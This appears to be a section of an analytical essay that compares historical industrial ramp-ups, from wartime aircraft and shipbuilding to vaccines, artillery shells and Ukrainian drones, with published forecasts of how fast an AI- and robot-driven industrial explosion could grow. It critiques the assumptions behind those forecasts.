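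Orders later grew, partly with money from Ukraine's allies. In the first half of 2026 the procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). The defence minister said more predictable contracts let manufacturers plan production and order parts ahead. The surge in deliveries in 2026 fits this explanation, though new firms and better production methods must also have helped.

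### Epoch AI's growth rates

Denain and Rivière include shells and drones in their comparison of sudden rises in demand. They estimate that combined American and European shell output grew 1.7-fold a year, after hardly growing before the war. American output grew much more slowly, at about 1.5-fold a year up to the summer of 2024 and 1.26-fold a year up to March 2026. French output grew about 1.2-fold a year. The estimate of 1.7 can be right only if other European producers grew much faster, or if it covers a short period or counts capacity as output. If American output had grown 1.7-fold a year from February 2022, it would have reached about 120,000 rounds a month by March 2026.

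Their figure for growth in drone production is 1.32-fold a year, up from 1.11-fold before the war. They label it as world production of FPV drones, but it probably includes many civilian drones. Ukraine's FPV deliveries alone grew almost 2.5-fold in 2025, and the 1.32-fold rate is close to their separate estimate for all drones, which put world output at about 16 million in 2025 and doubling every 33 months (about 1.29-fold a year).

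At that pace, the world would have made about 9.7 million drones in 2023. Ukraine's increase from 800,000 to at least 4 million would then account for half of the world's growth since, assuming the world total includes Ukrainian drones. Output in the rest of the world would have grown only about 1.16-fold a year, not much faster than before the war. The world average mostly reflects countries without a comparable emergency, so it is a poor guide to how fast drone production can grow when a government urgently needs more.

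### Whether either product had wartime priority

The United States used emergency contracting rules to expand shell production but did not mobilise its civilian economy. The Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025, a quarter of what the government committed to six COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 alone. The government did not stop car production to free machine tools and workers, as it had in 1942. Growth of 1.26-fold a year is therefore weak evidence of a physical limit on shell production, though Mesquite's failure shows that more money would not have solved every problem.

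Ukraine's drone production came closer to having wartime priority than American shell production did. Drone contracts from the first half of 2026 were worth about $8 billion at 2025 exchange rates, well over what the US Army spent on shells in three and a half years. But Ukraine is much poorer than the United States and also had to pay for the rest of the war, so its factories sometimes stood idle for lack of money. In October 2026, €15.4 billion of the European defence support available to Ukraine by the end of the year was still unused, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

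## What the fast ramp-ups have in common and where they differ

Production of shells and drones for the same war grew at very different rates, and the rates vary even more among the earlier cases. The times below are in months, counted from the order, contract or go-ahead unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Starting assets | Time to first unit | Time to rate | Doubling time during the climb | Main bottleneck | What people gave up |
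|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 at Boeing, Seattle | Proven bomber, working plant | 14 | At most 24 | 2.3 | Tools | Spare parts, later rework |
| New American aircraft plants | Existing designs, mostly new sites | 18 from groundbreaking | 31 from groundbreaking | 8.7 for the industry | Machine tools, then materials and labour | Spare parts, later rework |
| Ford's Willow Run | Another firm's bomber, bare site | 21 | 40 | 4.2 | Drawings, dies, workers | Discarded tooling |
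| Liberty ships, Oregon yard | Simple ship, old engine, bare site | 11 | Under 24 | 4 for all merchant ships | Shipways, then steel plate | Speed, some hull quality |
| Detroit tank arsenal | Army design, new plant | 8 | Unclear | Unclear | Machine tools | Not recorded |
| Ventilators at General Motors | Approved design, cleared plant | About 1 | About 5 to fill the order | Unclear | Parts | Several functions |
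| Hanford's B Reactor | New physics, bare site | 26 | About 26 | Does not apply | Drawings, labour | Money, a matching pilot plant |
| Oak Ridge's Y-12 | Laboratory process, bare site | About 13 | Not reached after 24 | Unclear | Faulty equipment | Money, an early pilot plant |
| Proximity fuze | Working prototypes, radio plants | 8 | No fixed rate | 4 | Vacuum tubes | Reliability |
| Synthetic rubber | German recipe, no large plants | Under 13 from Pearl Harbor | Under 36 from Pearl Harbor | 2.1, then 6.4 | Butadiene plants | Rubber quality, some aviation fuel |
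| Penicillin, Pfizer's Brooklyn plant | Experience with tanks, old ice factory | About 12 | Unclear | 1.9, then 5.7 nationally | Process knowledge | Money at risk |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Flu-vaccine research, existing plants | 9 | At most 21 | 2.2 | Trials, then supplies and filling | Years of process refinement |
| American 155 mm shells | Standard shell, working plants | Already in production | Not reached after 49 | 20, then no growth | Shell bodies | Competitive bidding |
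| Ukrainian drones | Imported parts, home workshops | Not recorded | No fixed rate | 10 | Orders and money | Standard models |

Every doubling time under three months covers a rise from very low output.

Five things might explain the differences between the cases: a finished design, spare plants and workers, parallel work at financial risk, a small product, and guaranteed demand. Most of the cases come from one country in one war, so no statistical test could separate these explanations, but we can still look for cases that don't fit them.

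### Finished designs

Producers with a finished design usually delivered their first unit sooner. The ventilators took about four weeks, while the Liberty ship and the B-17, both adapted from existing designs, took 11 and 14 months. DuPont, which had no reactor design when it got the order, took 26 months at Hanford. The fuze took eight months from the Navy's order, but 25 from the start of research.

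Two cases fit this pattern less well. The Army replaced its tank design after signing Chrysler's contract, and Chrysler still had a tank running within eight months. Ford took 21 months to deliver a bomber that was already in production elsewhere, but the drawings Ford received were incomplete, so the design was not really finished for a new manufacturer.

A finished design doesn't predict how fast output will grow. The 155 mm shell had one, but its output grew more slowly than anything else in the table.

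### Spare plants and workers

Pfizer's ice factory, the radio plants that made fuzes and the General Motors plant that made ventilators all fit the explanation that fast ramp-ups relied on existing plants. The shipyards are an exception, because many of them were new. Ukrainian drone makers had spare capacity, but it did not help when the government had no money for orders.

A single industry could grow quickly even when the economy had few spare workers. Ilzetzki notes that the American economy was close to full employment by the time of Pearl Harbor, but production of ships, rubber and fuzes all grew fastest after that. An industry with high priority could hire people away from other work, though specialists were harder to find, as Moderna learned in 2021.

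### Parallel work at financial risk

Moderna hired Lonza before it knew whether its vaccine worked, and the Army built K-25's main building before anyone could make the barrier the plant needed. Both decisions saved months. Ford also took risks to move faster with its early jigs, as did General Dynamics with its machinery for the Mesquite shell plant, but the results were much worse.

The difference may be in what people committed to early. K-25 needed a building and a power station whatever the barrier turned out to be, and Hanford needed pumps whatever the details of the reactor. Jigs and forging machines have to match the exact product, so making or buying them early is much riskier.

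### Small products

The size of a product does not reliably predict how fast its output can grow. Fuzes, vaccines, penicillin and ventilators are all small, and their output grew quickly. But merchant shipping output doubled as fast as fuze output, even though a Liberty ship was 441 feet long. Output of shells, which are also small, stalled.

The amount of plant needed for each useful unit is probably a better guide to how fast production can grow than the size of the product. An atomic bomb needed very little uranium-235, for example, but enriching it took enormous plants. Size still mattered for the fuze, which was cheap to test because it was small.

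### Certain demand

In nearly all the fast cases, a buyer had committed to taking the output. Pfizer's vaccine is a partial exception, because the American government would pay only for authorised doses. Producers waited when buyers hesitated, as American aircraft makers did in the summer of 1940 and Ukrainian drone makers did in 2024.

But guaranteed demand can't explain much of the difference between fast and slow cases, because Willow Run, Y-12 and Mesquite also had committed buyers. It seems almost necessary for a fast ramp-up but is clearly not enough.

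### The problem with famous successes

People write more about programmes that worked, so looking only at famous ramp-ups will make fast growth look normal. Suppose ten similar programmes have doubling times of 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 22 months. The average is 13 months, but if only the five fastest become famous, the average of the famous ones is 8 months.

The result can also depend on which cases are treated as comparable. Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". That range excludes two of the six cases in their main table, synthetic rubber (about 4.65) and FPV drones (about 1.2).

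American aircraft production in 1917 and 1918 and Germany's Type XXI submarine programme both had high priority and still fell short. The overall aircraft target comes from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *WWI Production*, and the submarine figures come from the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

| Programme | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft, all types | 22,625 in about a year | 11,754 by November 1918 |
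| American training aircraft | About 10,000 | 8,567 by the end of 1918 |
| American combat aircraft | 12,000 | 3,328 by November 1918 |
| Type XXI submarines | 152 by the end of October 1944 | 118 by the end of the war, four of them ready for combat |
| Type XXIII submarines, a smaller type | 140 by the end of October 1944 | 59 by the end of the war |

### American aircraft in 1917 and 1918

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its industry had built fewer than 800 planes in the previous 12 months. In July, Congress voted $640 million for aircraft, as Bradsher recounts in *Penguins Don't Fly*. The War Department had assured its members that the planes would be at the front by May 1918, according to *American Failure*.

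Production of training aircraft came fairly close to the target. Curtiss was already making a suitable trainer, and monthly output of basic trainers rose from 9 in June 1917 to 756 in March 1918, doubling every 1.4 months.

Combat aircraft took much longer because nobody in the country had designed a modern one. Officials chose European models and tried to fit them with the new American Liberty engine. A sample of the British DH-4, a two-seat observation plane and bomber, arrived in July 1917, but engineers did not settle the American design until April 1918. Output then rose from 153 in May to 1,097 in October, doubling every 1.8 months. The Army had ordered more than 12,000 DH-4s but received 4,846, and the early ones were poorly built, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *De Havilland DH-4*.

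The Bristol fighter never reached quantity production. Curtiss had a contract for 2,000, but the government kept changing who was in charge of the redesign and gave up on the plane in June 1918.

The politician Charles Evans Hughes led an official investigation that year. Witnesses told him that Standard Aircraft had produced nothing by late March because it lacked drawings, and that the car-body maker Fisher sat idle waiting for information (Hughes (1919), in *Abstract of Aircraft Investigation*). These are individual claims, some from people with grievances, but they are believable because the DH-4 design was late.

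In August 1918 a senator called the programme "a conspicuous failure". A later reassessment on the site From Balloons to Drones puts more of the blame on unrealistic expectations, and the production figures partly support this. Deliveries to the Army rose 6.6-fold between 1917 and 1918. At its October 1918 rate, the industry would have needed about 23 months to build the 22,000 planes that officials had planned to get in 12, and the war ended before it could reach that total.

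### Germany's Type XXI submarine

The Type XXI was a new kind of submarine, designed for high speed under water. Like the Liberty ships, it was assembled from prefabricated sections, but it had a radically new hull and went into mass production without trials. According to Weapons and Warfare, the material for 180 to 200 boats would have been scrap if the design had failed.

Karl Dönitz, the commander of the German navy, expected 152 Type XXI submarines by the end of October 1944. When the war ended about six months later, shipyards had completed 118 (78% of that number), but only four (less than 3%) were ready for combat. Of the 1,170 boats planned, 267 were still under construction and 785 had been cancelled (*Type XXI submarine*). A post-war technical report, *Former German Submarine Type XXI* (1946), found that the builders had started before the design was completely thought out, and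 that the boats had a number of faults as a result.

Bombing was a cause as well as haste. Shipyards were busy repairing bomb damage, and an air raid in March 1945 hit a huge, almost finished submarine bunker. Jones (2014), in *Innovation for Its Own Sake*, thinks the programme looks more rational given Germany's wartime priorities. He also treats it as a leading example of an "irrational faith in technology", according to The National Interest's *The Strange Tale of Nazi Germany's Super Submarines*.

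Both failed programmes had high priority, a guaranteed buyer and a lot of work done in parallel despite the risk that it would be wasted, so those conditions alone can't explain the successes. Both lacked a finished design. The American trainers are especially good evidence that this matters, because they had the same buyer as the combat planes and were built in some of the same factories. They were also simpler aircraft, which must account for some of the difference.

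Two programmes known for falling short can't show how often high-priority programmes fail. To measure that, someone would have to list every high-priority programme at its start and track how each one turned out.

### One industry and the whole economy

American manufacturing output roughly tripled between 1938 and 1943, a doubling time of a little over three years. Aircraft output by weight doubled more than four times as fast, but aircraft makers could draw on the rest of manufacturing.

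The United States began its ramp-up with many people out of work. Unemployment fell from 10.9% in May 1940 to 1.5% in August 1945 (Rockoff 2025, *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*). If the labour force had stayed the same size, that fall would have raised total employment by about 11%. Factories also hired people from outside the labour force, including many women and teenagers. Once all these people are working, an economy can't grow by hiring them again.

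Rockoff finds that real consumer spending fell from 1941 to 1942 but stayed above its 1940 level throughout the war, even though people could not buy new cars. The country therefore did not make room for weapons production only by cutting consumer goods, though rationing and price controls make the spending figures uncertain.

The growth in manufacturing is uncertain too. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) reports that by 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production, a standard measure, was based on hours worked. Statisticians had marked up those hours using mostly optimistic assumptions about productivity. If output grew 2.5-fold instead of threefold, the doubling time was closer to four years.

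### Did mobilisation make factories less productive?

Alexander Field argues that US manufacturing became less productive during the Second World War. He estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing rose 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941, then fell 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. The fall was steepest from 1941 to 1945, when *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* puts it at 5.1% a year, or almost a fifth over the four years.

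Field's calculation subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Between 1941 and 1948 manufacturing capital, including government-owned plants, grew 6.75% a year, so the capital term alone subtracts about two percentage points a year. The long-run decline therefore mostly reflects manufacturers having much more equipment while output per hour of labour hardly changed. Some of that equipment was specialised for weapons that nobody was ordering by 1948, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well the factories ran in 1943.

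Field attributes most of the decline to sudden changes in what factories made. Shortages, hoarding and interrupted production added to it. Switching products can lower productivity even when each product takes less labour as the factory gains experience. Suppose a factory cuts the labour in one product from 100 hours to 50, then switches to another product of equal value that starts at 120 hours and falls to 60. Labour per unit halved for both products, but the factory now needs 60 hours to produce the same value it had been producing in 50.

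Field names the economist Robert Gordon as a sceptic of this claim. Ilzetzki describes the more common view that productivity must have risen, because weapons output surged at falling cost after the economy had run out of idle workers. In Ilzetzki's own data, aircraft plants became more productive as orders grew.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because Ilzetzki follows the same aircraft model in the same plant, while Field's totals include switches between products. The size of the wartime fall is hard to establish because about 40% of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no ordinary market price. For example, a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. Switching to B-29s left output per dollar unchanged if each was worth three B-24s, but cut it by a third if each was worth only two. Government economists had no good way to decide what a B-29 was worth, and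 during the war they assumed that munitions prices were flat.

Field's estimate for 1941 to 1948 avoids much of this problem by comparing two years in which the economy mostly made civilian goods. He also cites a government study that found labour productivity in manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914, and later research that found it fell in the first years of post-war military build-ups. He is probably right that productivity fell during the war, but 5.1% a year is a rough figure.

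Output rose anyway because the country added so much labour and equipment. In 1944, government-owned plants and machinery increased the capital available to manufacturers by about half.

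## What the ramp-ups imply for an AI-driven industrial explosion

By the end of the Second World War, the United States had few people left to hire. If robots could do the work, an economy could manufacture more workers, and growth would not have to slow once everyone had a job. The main forecasts of an industrial explosion all start from this idea but use different data: the cost of robots, government tables of what each industry buys, and the record of past emergencies.

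### From AI-directed workers to robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they call rough. In the first, AI directs human workers. It monitors them through cameras and microphones, advises them as they work and reorganises whole factories. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines copy themselves, perhaps within days or weeks.

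They expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold. Better direction would make the average worker about twice as productive, better organisation would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. The product is 12, which they round to 10. A forum version of the note, *The industrial explosion*, adds that the gain could come within a few years.

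The tenfold estimate is probably too high. The best firms do better partly because they have the best workers and machines, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the difference twice. Twice as many workers would also need more equipment and materials. During World War II, American manufacturing output only tripled in five years, even with far more people and equipment. Boeing did much better with the B-17, but it was making thousands of copies of a single bomber.

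For the second stage, Forethought estimates how long physical capital (factories, machines and infrastructure) takes to produce its own value in new capital. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. (The note prints billions, evidently a slip.) Dividing the second figure by the first gives about two years. If the new machines started producing immediately, growth would compound:

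doubling time = ln 2 × 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 1.4 years

Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI control would make the capital two to four times as productive, which brings their estimate down to a year or less.

Their other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night at twice the average worker's pace, so it does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years, an industry that doubles every year has to recover that cost in one. Building in weeks instead of years would also be very expensive. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineering and management then shorten it to about a year.

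Both estimates reach a doubling time of one year only if AI makes production much more efficient. Davidson and Hadshar seem aware of how uncertain this is, because they end their appendix by putting the first doubling times at "a few years". They also note that output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years.

They expect growth to speed up later as robots get cheaper to make. From past experience curves, they estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling in robots took a year, nine doublings would take about 4.2 years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate. However, Lafond and colleagues attributed only about half of wartime cost reductions to experience and the rest to time. If only the part due to experience carried over to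 very fast growth, the same nine doublings would take almost six years.

The fastest doubling times come from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Past ramp-ups offer no evidence about machines that could multiply that quickly.

### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder asks what would happen once AI could do the work people do at a competitive cost, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses American input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. For each product, total output has to cover three uses:

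x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of outputs and g is the growth rate. A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace as it wears out, and K the equipment it needs per unit of yearly output. The maximum growth rate is the highest g at which every industry still gets the materials and equipment it needs, if people consume nothing and the economy reinvests all its output.

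The table shows his growth rates as doubling times in years. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it. "Emergency" means staffing plants around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Plants used as now | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel take twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
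| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Yearly doubling therefore depends on running plants around the clock and reinvesting nearly everything. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if half of output is reinvested. He also says it would not matter much if robots and chips were ten times as expensive, but in the technical version this lengthens the doubling time under emergency use from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Even the slower figures would be extraordinary, and they assume no new technology beyond what automating labour requires.

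No existing economy could start growing at these rates, because none makes enough of the goods needed to expand industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17% in the fastest-growing economy, and primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Energy grows slowly while industry shifts toward making these goods. Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Generation is slow to expand because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment.

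The first of those doublings seems reasonable, since total manufacturing output doubled in a little over three years during the war. Nothing in the record is comparable to the second. By the end of the wartime doubling, American manufacturers were running out of idle workers, whereas Binder's economy would be producing robots by the million.

In a discussion of *The AI industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that advanced computer chips could be the real limit, because chip factories are very complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment needed, and that industry could start building more chip plants earlier to make up for the delay. He conceded that the problem might not be visible in his tables because chips are counted within a larger sector. The objection deserves to be taken seriously, because a part can stop production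 even if it is a tiny share of the total cost. In the case of the proximity fuze, several companies never managed to make the cheap vacuum tubes it needed in quantity.

Economists disagree about whether such limits would hold back the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links limit explosive growth, because tasks that improve slowly hold back those that improve quickly. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is true only if the freed workers can learn the remaining task. In 2021 Lonza could not find enough skilled people to make vaccines, even though people in other industries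 were out of work.

Binder's calculation also assumes that full automation has already happened. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum commented, rightly it seems, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### Epoch AI's demand-shock method

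Denain and Rivière make the most direct use of history. They compare how fast output of a product grew before and after a sudden rise in demand, and find that the shock usually multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They then apply the same multiplier to robots. If output doubles every d months before the shock, and the shock multiplies yearly growth by m, then

new doubling time = 12 / (12/d + log₂ m)

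The most useful case in the published estimate is four-legged robots, which firms buy mostly for inspection and security. Makers produced about 81,000 in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that annual growth factor by 1.4 gives 3.2-fold growth a year and a doubling time of 7.1 months, while multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.1-fold growth a year and a doubling time of 5.1 months. The published range for the doubling time is five to eight months.

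| Robot type | Doubling time now, months | After a 1.4-fold shock | After a 2.2-fold shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robots | 10 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Drones | 33 | 14.1 | 8.0 |
| Wheeled robots | 42 | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Robotic arms | 98 | 19.7 | 9.5 |

Denain and Rivière give a range of 10 to 16 months for the three older types, which is narrower than their multipliers imply. The multipliers leave out two cases, drones and synthetic rubber, and including them would widen the range for four-legged robots to between 3.5 and 8.3 months.

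An emergency may push an industry towards the fastest growth its factories and suppliers can manage, rather than multiply its earlier growth rate. Soviet tank output grew 1.3-fold a year before the war and 1.9-fold a year during it. Output of four-legged robots already grows faster than that wartime rate without any emergency, so the Soviet case gives little reason to expect it to speed up by 45%. After the shock, output in the six cases doubled about every 5 to 30 months. This range of absolute rates is less precise than the published range, but it probably summarises the evidence more fairly.

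In Denain and Rivière's example, demand for humanoid robots jumps at the end of 2027, when makers are producing about 200,000 a year. The method alone gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for factory construction and scarce parts, they call 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible.

The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one type a year, and each humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most about 500,000 robots a year, if nobody else bought any. By one estimate, production could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock.

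Factory space looks like less of a problem. By one estimate, making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet, roughly the area of 20 of Tesla's largest plants. The American aircraft industry added over 90 million square feet between January 1941 and January 1943.

These forecasts assume that ordinary engineers and workers run everything. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, and they do not model superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) directing the work. They describe how an industrial explosion might begin but do not test whether it could continue.

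### The argument from history

None of these writers sets out a full argument from past ramp-ups to an industrial explosion. A reasonable version would go as follows.

1. In past emergencies, people doubled the output of complex goods in anything from a few months to a year, several times in a row.
2. AI that could run robots would create demand for machinery at least as strong, and the demand would last.
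3. AI and robots could do the work of engineers, builders, toolmakers and operators at least as fast as people did.
4. Supplies of steel, electricity, chips and machine tools could grow as fast as the industries that use them.
5. Industry as a whole could therefore double about once a year.

The first premise is true of the successful programmes, but it doesn't show how often such programmes succeed, and people sometimes stretch it too far. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. Carmakers build about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If robots weigh 80 kilograms and half the capacity is lost in conversion, the same factories could make over 800 million of them. But going from Todd's starting figure of 10,000 to a billion in five years takes 16.6 doublings, one every 3.6 months.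 The fuze makers managed 6.3 doublings at about four months each. Todd agreed in the LessWrong discussion of the piece that even wartime industry did not sustain tenfold yearly growth for five years. Weight is also a poor guide to what a factory can make. Ford could reuse only about a tenth of its tools for aircraft engines.

The second premise is plausible if the robots are good enough. Todd estimates that a humanoid could eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run. Some people doubt that anyone would want so many goods. One reader of Binder's series, for example, asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that governments in an arms race have no natural limit on what they want. The war supports this reply, since households bought none of the munitions that American factories made.

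The historical cases provide no evidence for the third premise, because people did the work in all of them. Today's robots fall well short of it. Epoch AI reports that they typically work three to ten times more slowly than people, and that developers rarely show them handling new tasks without retraining. At those speeds, a robot working 20 hours a day does between two and seven hours of human work. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics expected to ship only hundreds of robots in 2025, though its factory could build more than 10,000 a year. For now, a lack of buyers and useful skills seems to limit the use of robots more than factory capacity does.

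The historical argument is weakest on the fourth premise. Aircraft makers outgrew the rest of manufacturing by taking metal, tools and workers from it. Binder's tables fill this gap because his calculation requires every input to grow along with everything else. Anyone who thinks industry could double every year is therefore relying mostly on his calculation, with the ramp-ups as evidence that factories can be built and start producing fast enough.

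### Why AI could beat the record

One LessWrong reader commenting on *How quickly could robots scale up* argued that perhaps five times wartime speeds should be a lower bound if superintelligence were involved at every level. Todd guesses that superintelligence would make a scale-up 2 to 10 times as fast as anything in history. Some of the things that slowed past ramp-ups would indeed matter less.

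Skilled people were scarce in almost every case, and wartime aircraft firms could not add experienced managers as fast as they added workers. A company could run as many copies of an AI manager as its computers allowed. This may be the best reason to expect an AI-driven expansion to be faster than any of these ramp-ups, because money did so little to relieve the shortage of managers.

Cheap labour would help less with other shortages. Shipyards that built hulls faster needed proportionately more steel plate. Robots could work nights, but many wartime plants already ran at night. Willow Run operated for 108 of the 168 hours in a week, so running without a break would have added at most 56% to its hours.

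Past programmes also lost time because people did not know how to make the product. Ford redrew thousands of B-24 drawings, and nobody could make K-25's barrier when construction began. AI might design the process properly at the start and pass on everything one factory learned to the next. Boeing and its partners greatly reduced learning loss just by sharing drawings and improvements, so better sharing would probably save months.

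People disagree about how much of the missing knowledge an AI could work out for itself. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, answers that companies would train AI on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by reading and trying things. Hanford partly supports both views. Knowing about xenon helped F Reactor reach full power in less than half the time B Reactor took, but physicists got that knowledge by running B Reactor.

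The fifth part of *The AI industrial explosion* leaves open whether manufacturers would know what to build. Binder thinks they could produce the necessary robots and machines in a few years once they knew.

Finally, demand sometimes ended before production reached its limit, as it did for aircraft and synthetic rubber in 1944. Longer wars would have produced higher peaks, but not necessarily faster growth. Growth in aircraft output had already slowed in 1943, when the government still wanted every plane it could get.

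A fivefold speed-up is hard to justify from any of this. If AI speeds up part of a job by a factor a, and a share s of the original time can't be shortened, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

New aircraft plants took 31 months to reach full operation. If a third of that time had been unavoidable waiting, for concrete to set, machines to arrive or trial runs to finish, doing the rest instantly would have made the project only three times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, less than a fifth of the time could be waiting. Nobody has measured that share for these plants. Advanced AI might find processes with less waiting, but an estimate that assumes this relies on a guess about new technology, and wartime history no longer provides a lower bound.

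### Why the record may flatter the future

Wartime industries grew partly by taking resources from the rest of the economy, and a young robot industry could do the same. At $30,000 each, 10 million robots a year would cost $300 billion, which the world economy could cover by making less of other things. A billion robots a year would cost $30 trillion, more than ten times the value American manufacturers added in 2022. Prices would fall long before then, but somewhere between these figures the industry would have to expand its own supplies of metal and power. Forethought replies that robots will be cheaper and better by the time that happens. Binder's four-year wait for electricity suggests that the shortage could come before those improvements.

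The United States also began its mobilisation with idle workers and machinery. Today's factories have spare hours too, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, moving from current to emergency use raises the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.85 a year with free labour. Longer running hours raise the growth rate permanently, unlike putting the unemployed back to work, because every new factory can also run around the clock. So the objection about idle capacity is weaker against an automated economy than it first appears.

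Many of the programmes had a head start because they built existing designs. Germany's Type XXI submarine programme used a new design and fell far short of its goals. Robot production does not have this head start yet, because no good general-purpose robot exists. Once one does, factories everywhere can copy it, and small changes to its software will not require new dies.

A robot that works in a demonstration may be far from one that factories can rely on. Cotra and Lee disagree strongly about how far. Cotra thinks AI that could maintain and expand itself without people will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee stresses repairs, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth buying at any scale. He expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

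Lee's estimate implies growth rates close to Denain and Rivière's. If the count starts at 1,000 robots, reaching 100 million in 10 to 20 years means doubling every 7 to 14 months, and reaching a billion in the same time means doubling every 6 to 12. They disagree mostly about when a good enough robot will exist.

The small starting base affects all of these comparisons. Humanoid robots start from very low output, as the fastest earlier cases did, so their early growth could easily match the wartime record. That growth would be little evidence of how the wider economy was growing, just as the first year of synthetic rubber production was for American industry.

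### The first factories and the growth afterwards

A robot boom would begin with a wait, while builders put up factories and suppliers expanded. If the wait is L and output then doubles every D years, the time to reach N times the starting output is

time = L + D × log₂ N

If output doubles every year, an eightfold rise takes 3.75 years when the first factories take nine months to build and 5.5 years when they take two and a half years. Nine months is the best recent pace in China. A thousandfold rise takes 10.7 or 12.5 years, so the same delay matters much less.

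The wait explains most of the gap between Denain and Rivière's two forecasts for four-legged robots. In their example, makers produce about 500,000 a year when demand jumps at the end of 2027. Three years of growth at the shock rates gives 17 to 65 million a year. If one of those years is spent getting ready, two years of growth at the same rates gives 5 to 13 million, close to the 8 to 15 million they settle on after considering factories and parts.

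In a self-reproducing economy, the construction delay would recur with each generation of factories. American aircraft output could double in much less time than it took to build a new plant, because construction firms and toolmakers outside the industry were equipping dozens of plants at once and did not need finished bombers to do it. An automated economy would need the output of its existing factories to build the next ones, and the capital tied up in each new factory would produce nothing until the factory was finished.

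*The AI Industrial Explosion* accounts for construction delays. With emergency use and no delays, output doubles in about 0.9 years. If buildings take effect a year after the economy commits resources to them and equipment takes six months, the doubling time is 1.3 years, and if buildings take two years, it is 1.5. Binder counts the average wait for each piece of capital, which is roughly half the construction time. A wartime aircraft plant that took 31 months to build would therefore count as a delay of about 15 months, between the one-year and two-year cases. Wartime building speeds would add about half a year to each doubling, but an automated economy would still grow very fast.

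For the first few years, different industries could grow at very different rates. Robot makers might double output every six months from a tiny base while electricity generation took four years to double once. An observer who looked only at robot production would expect the economy to explode within months, but might not notice anything unusual from electricity generation alone.
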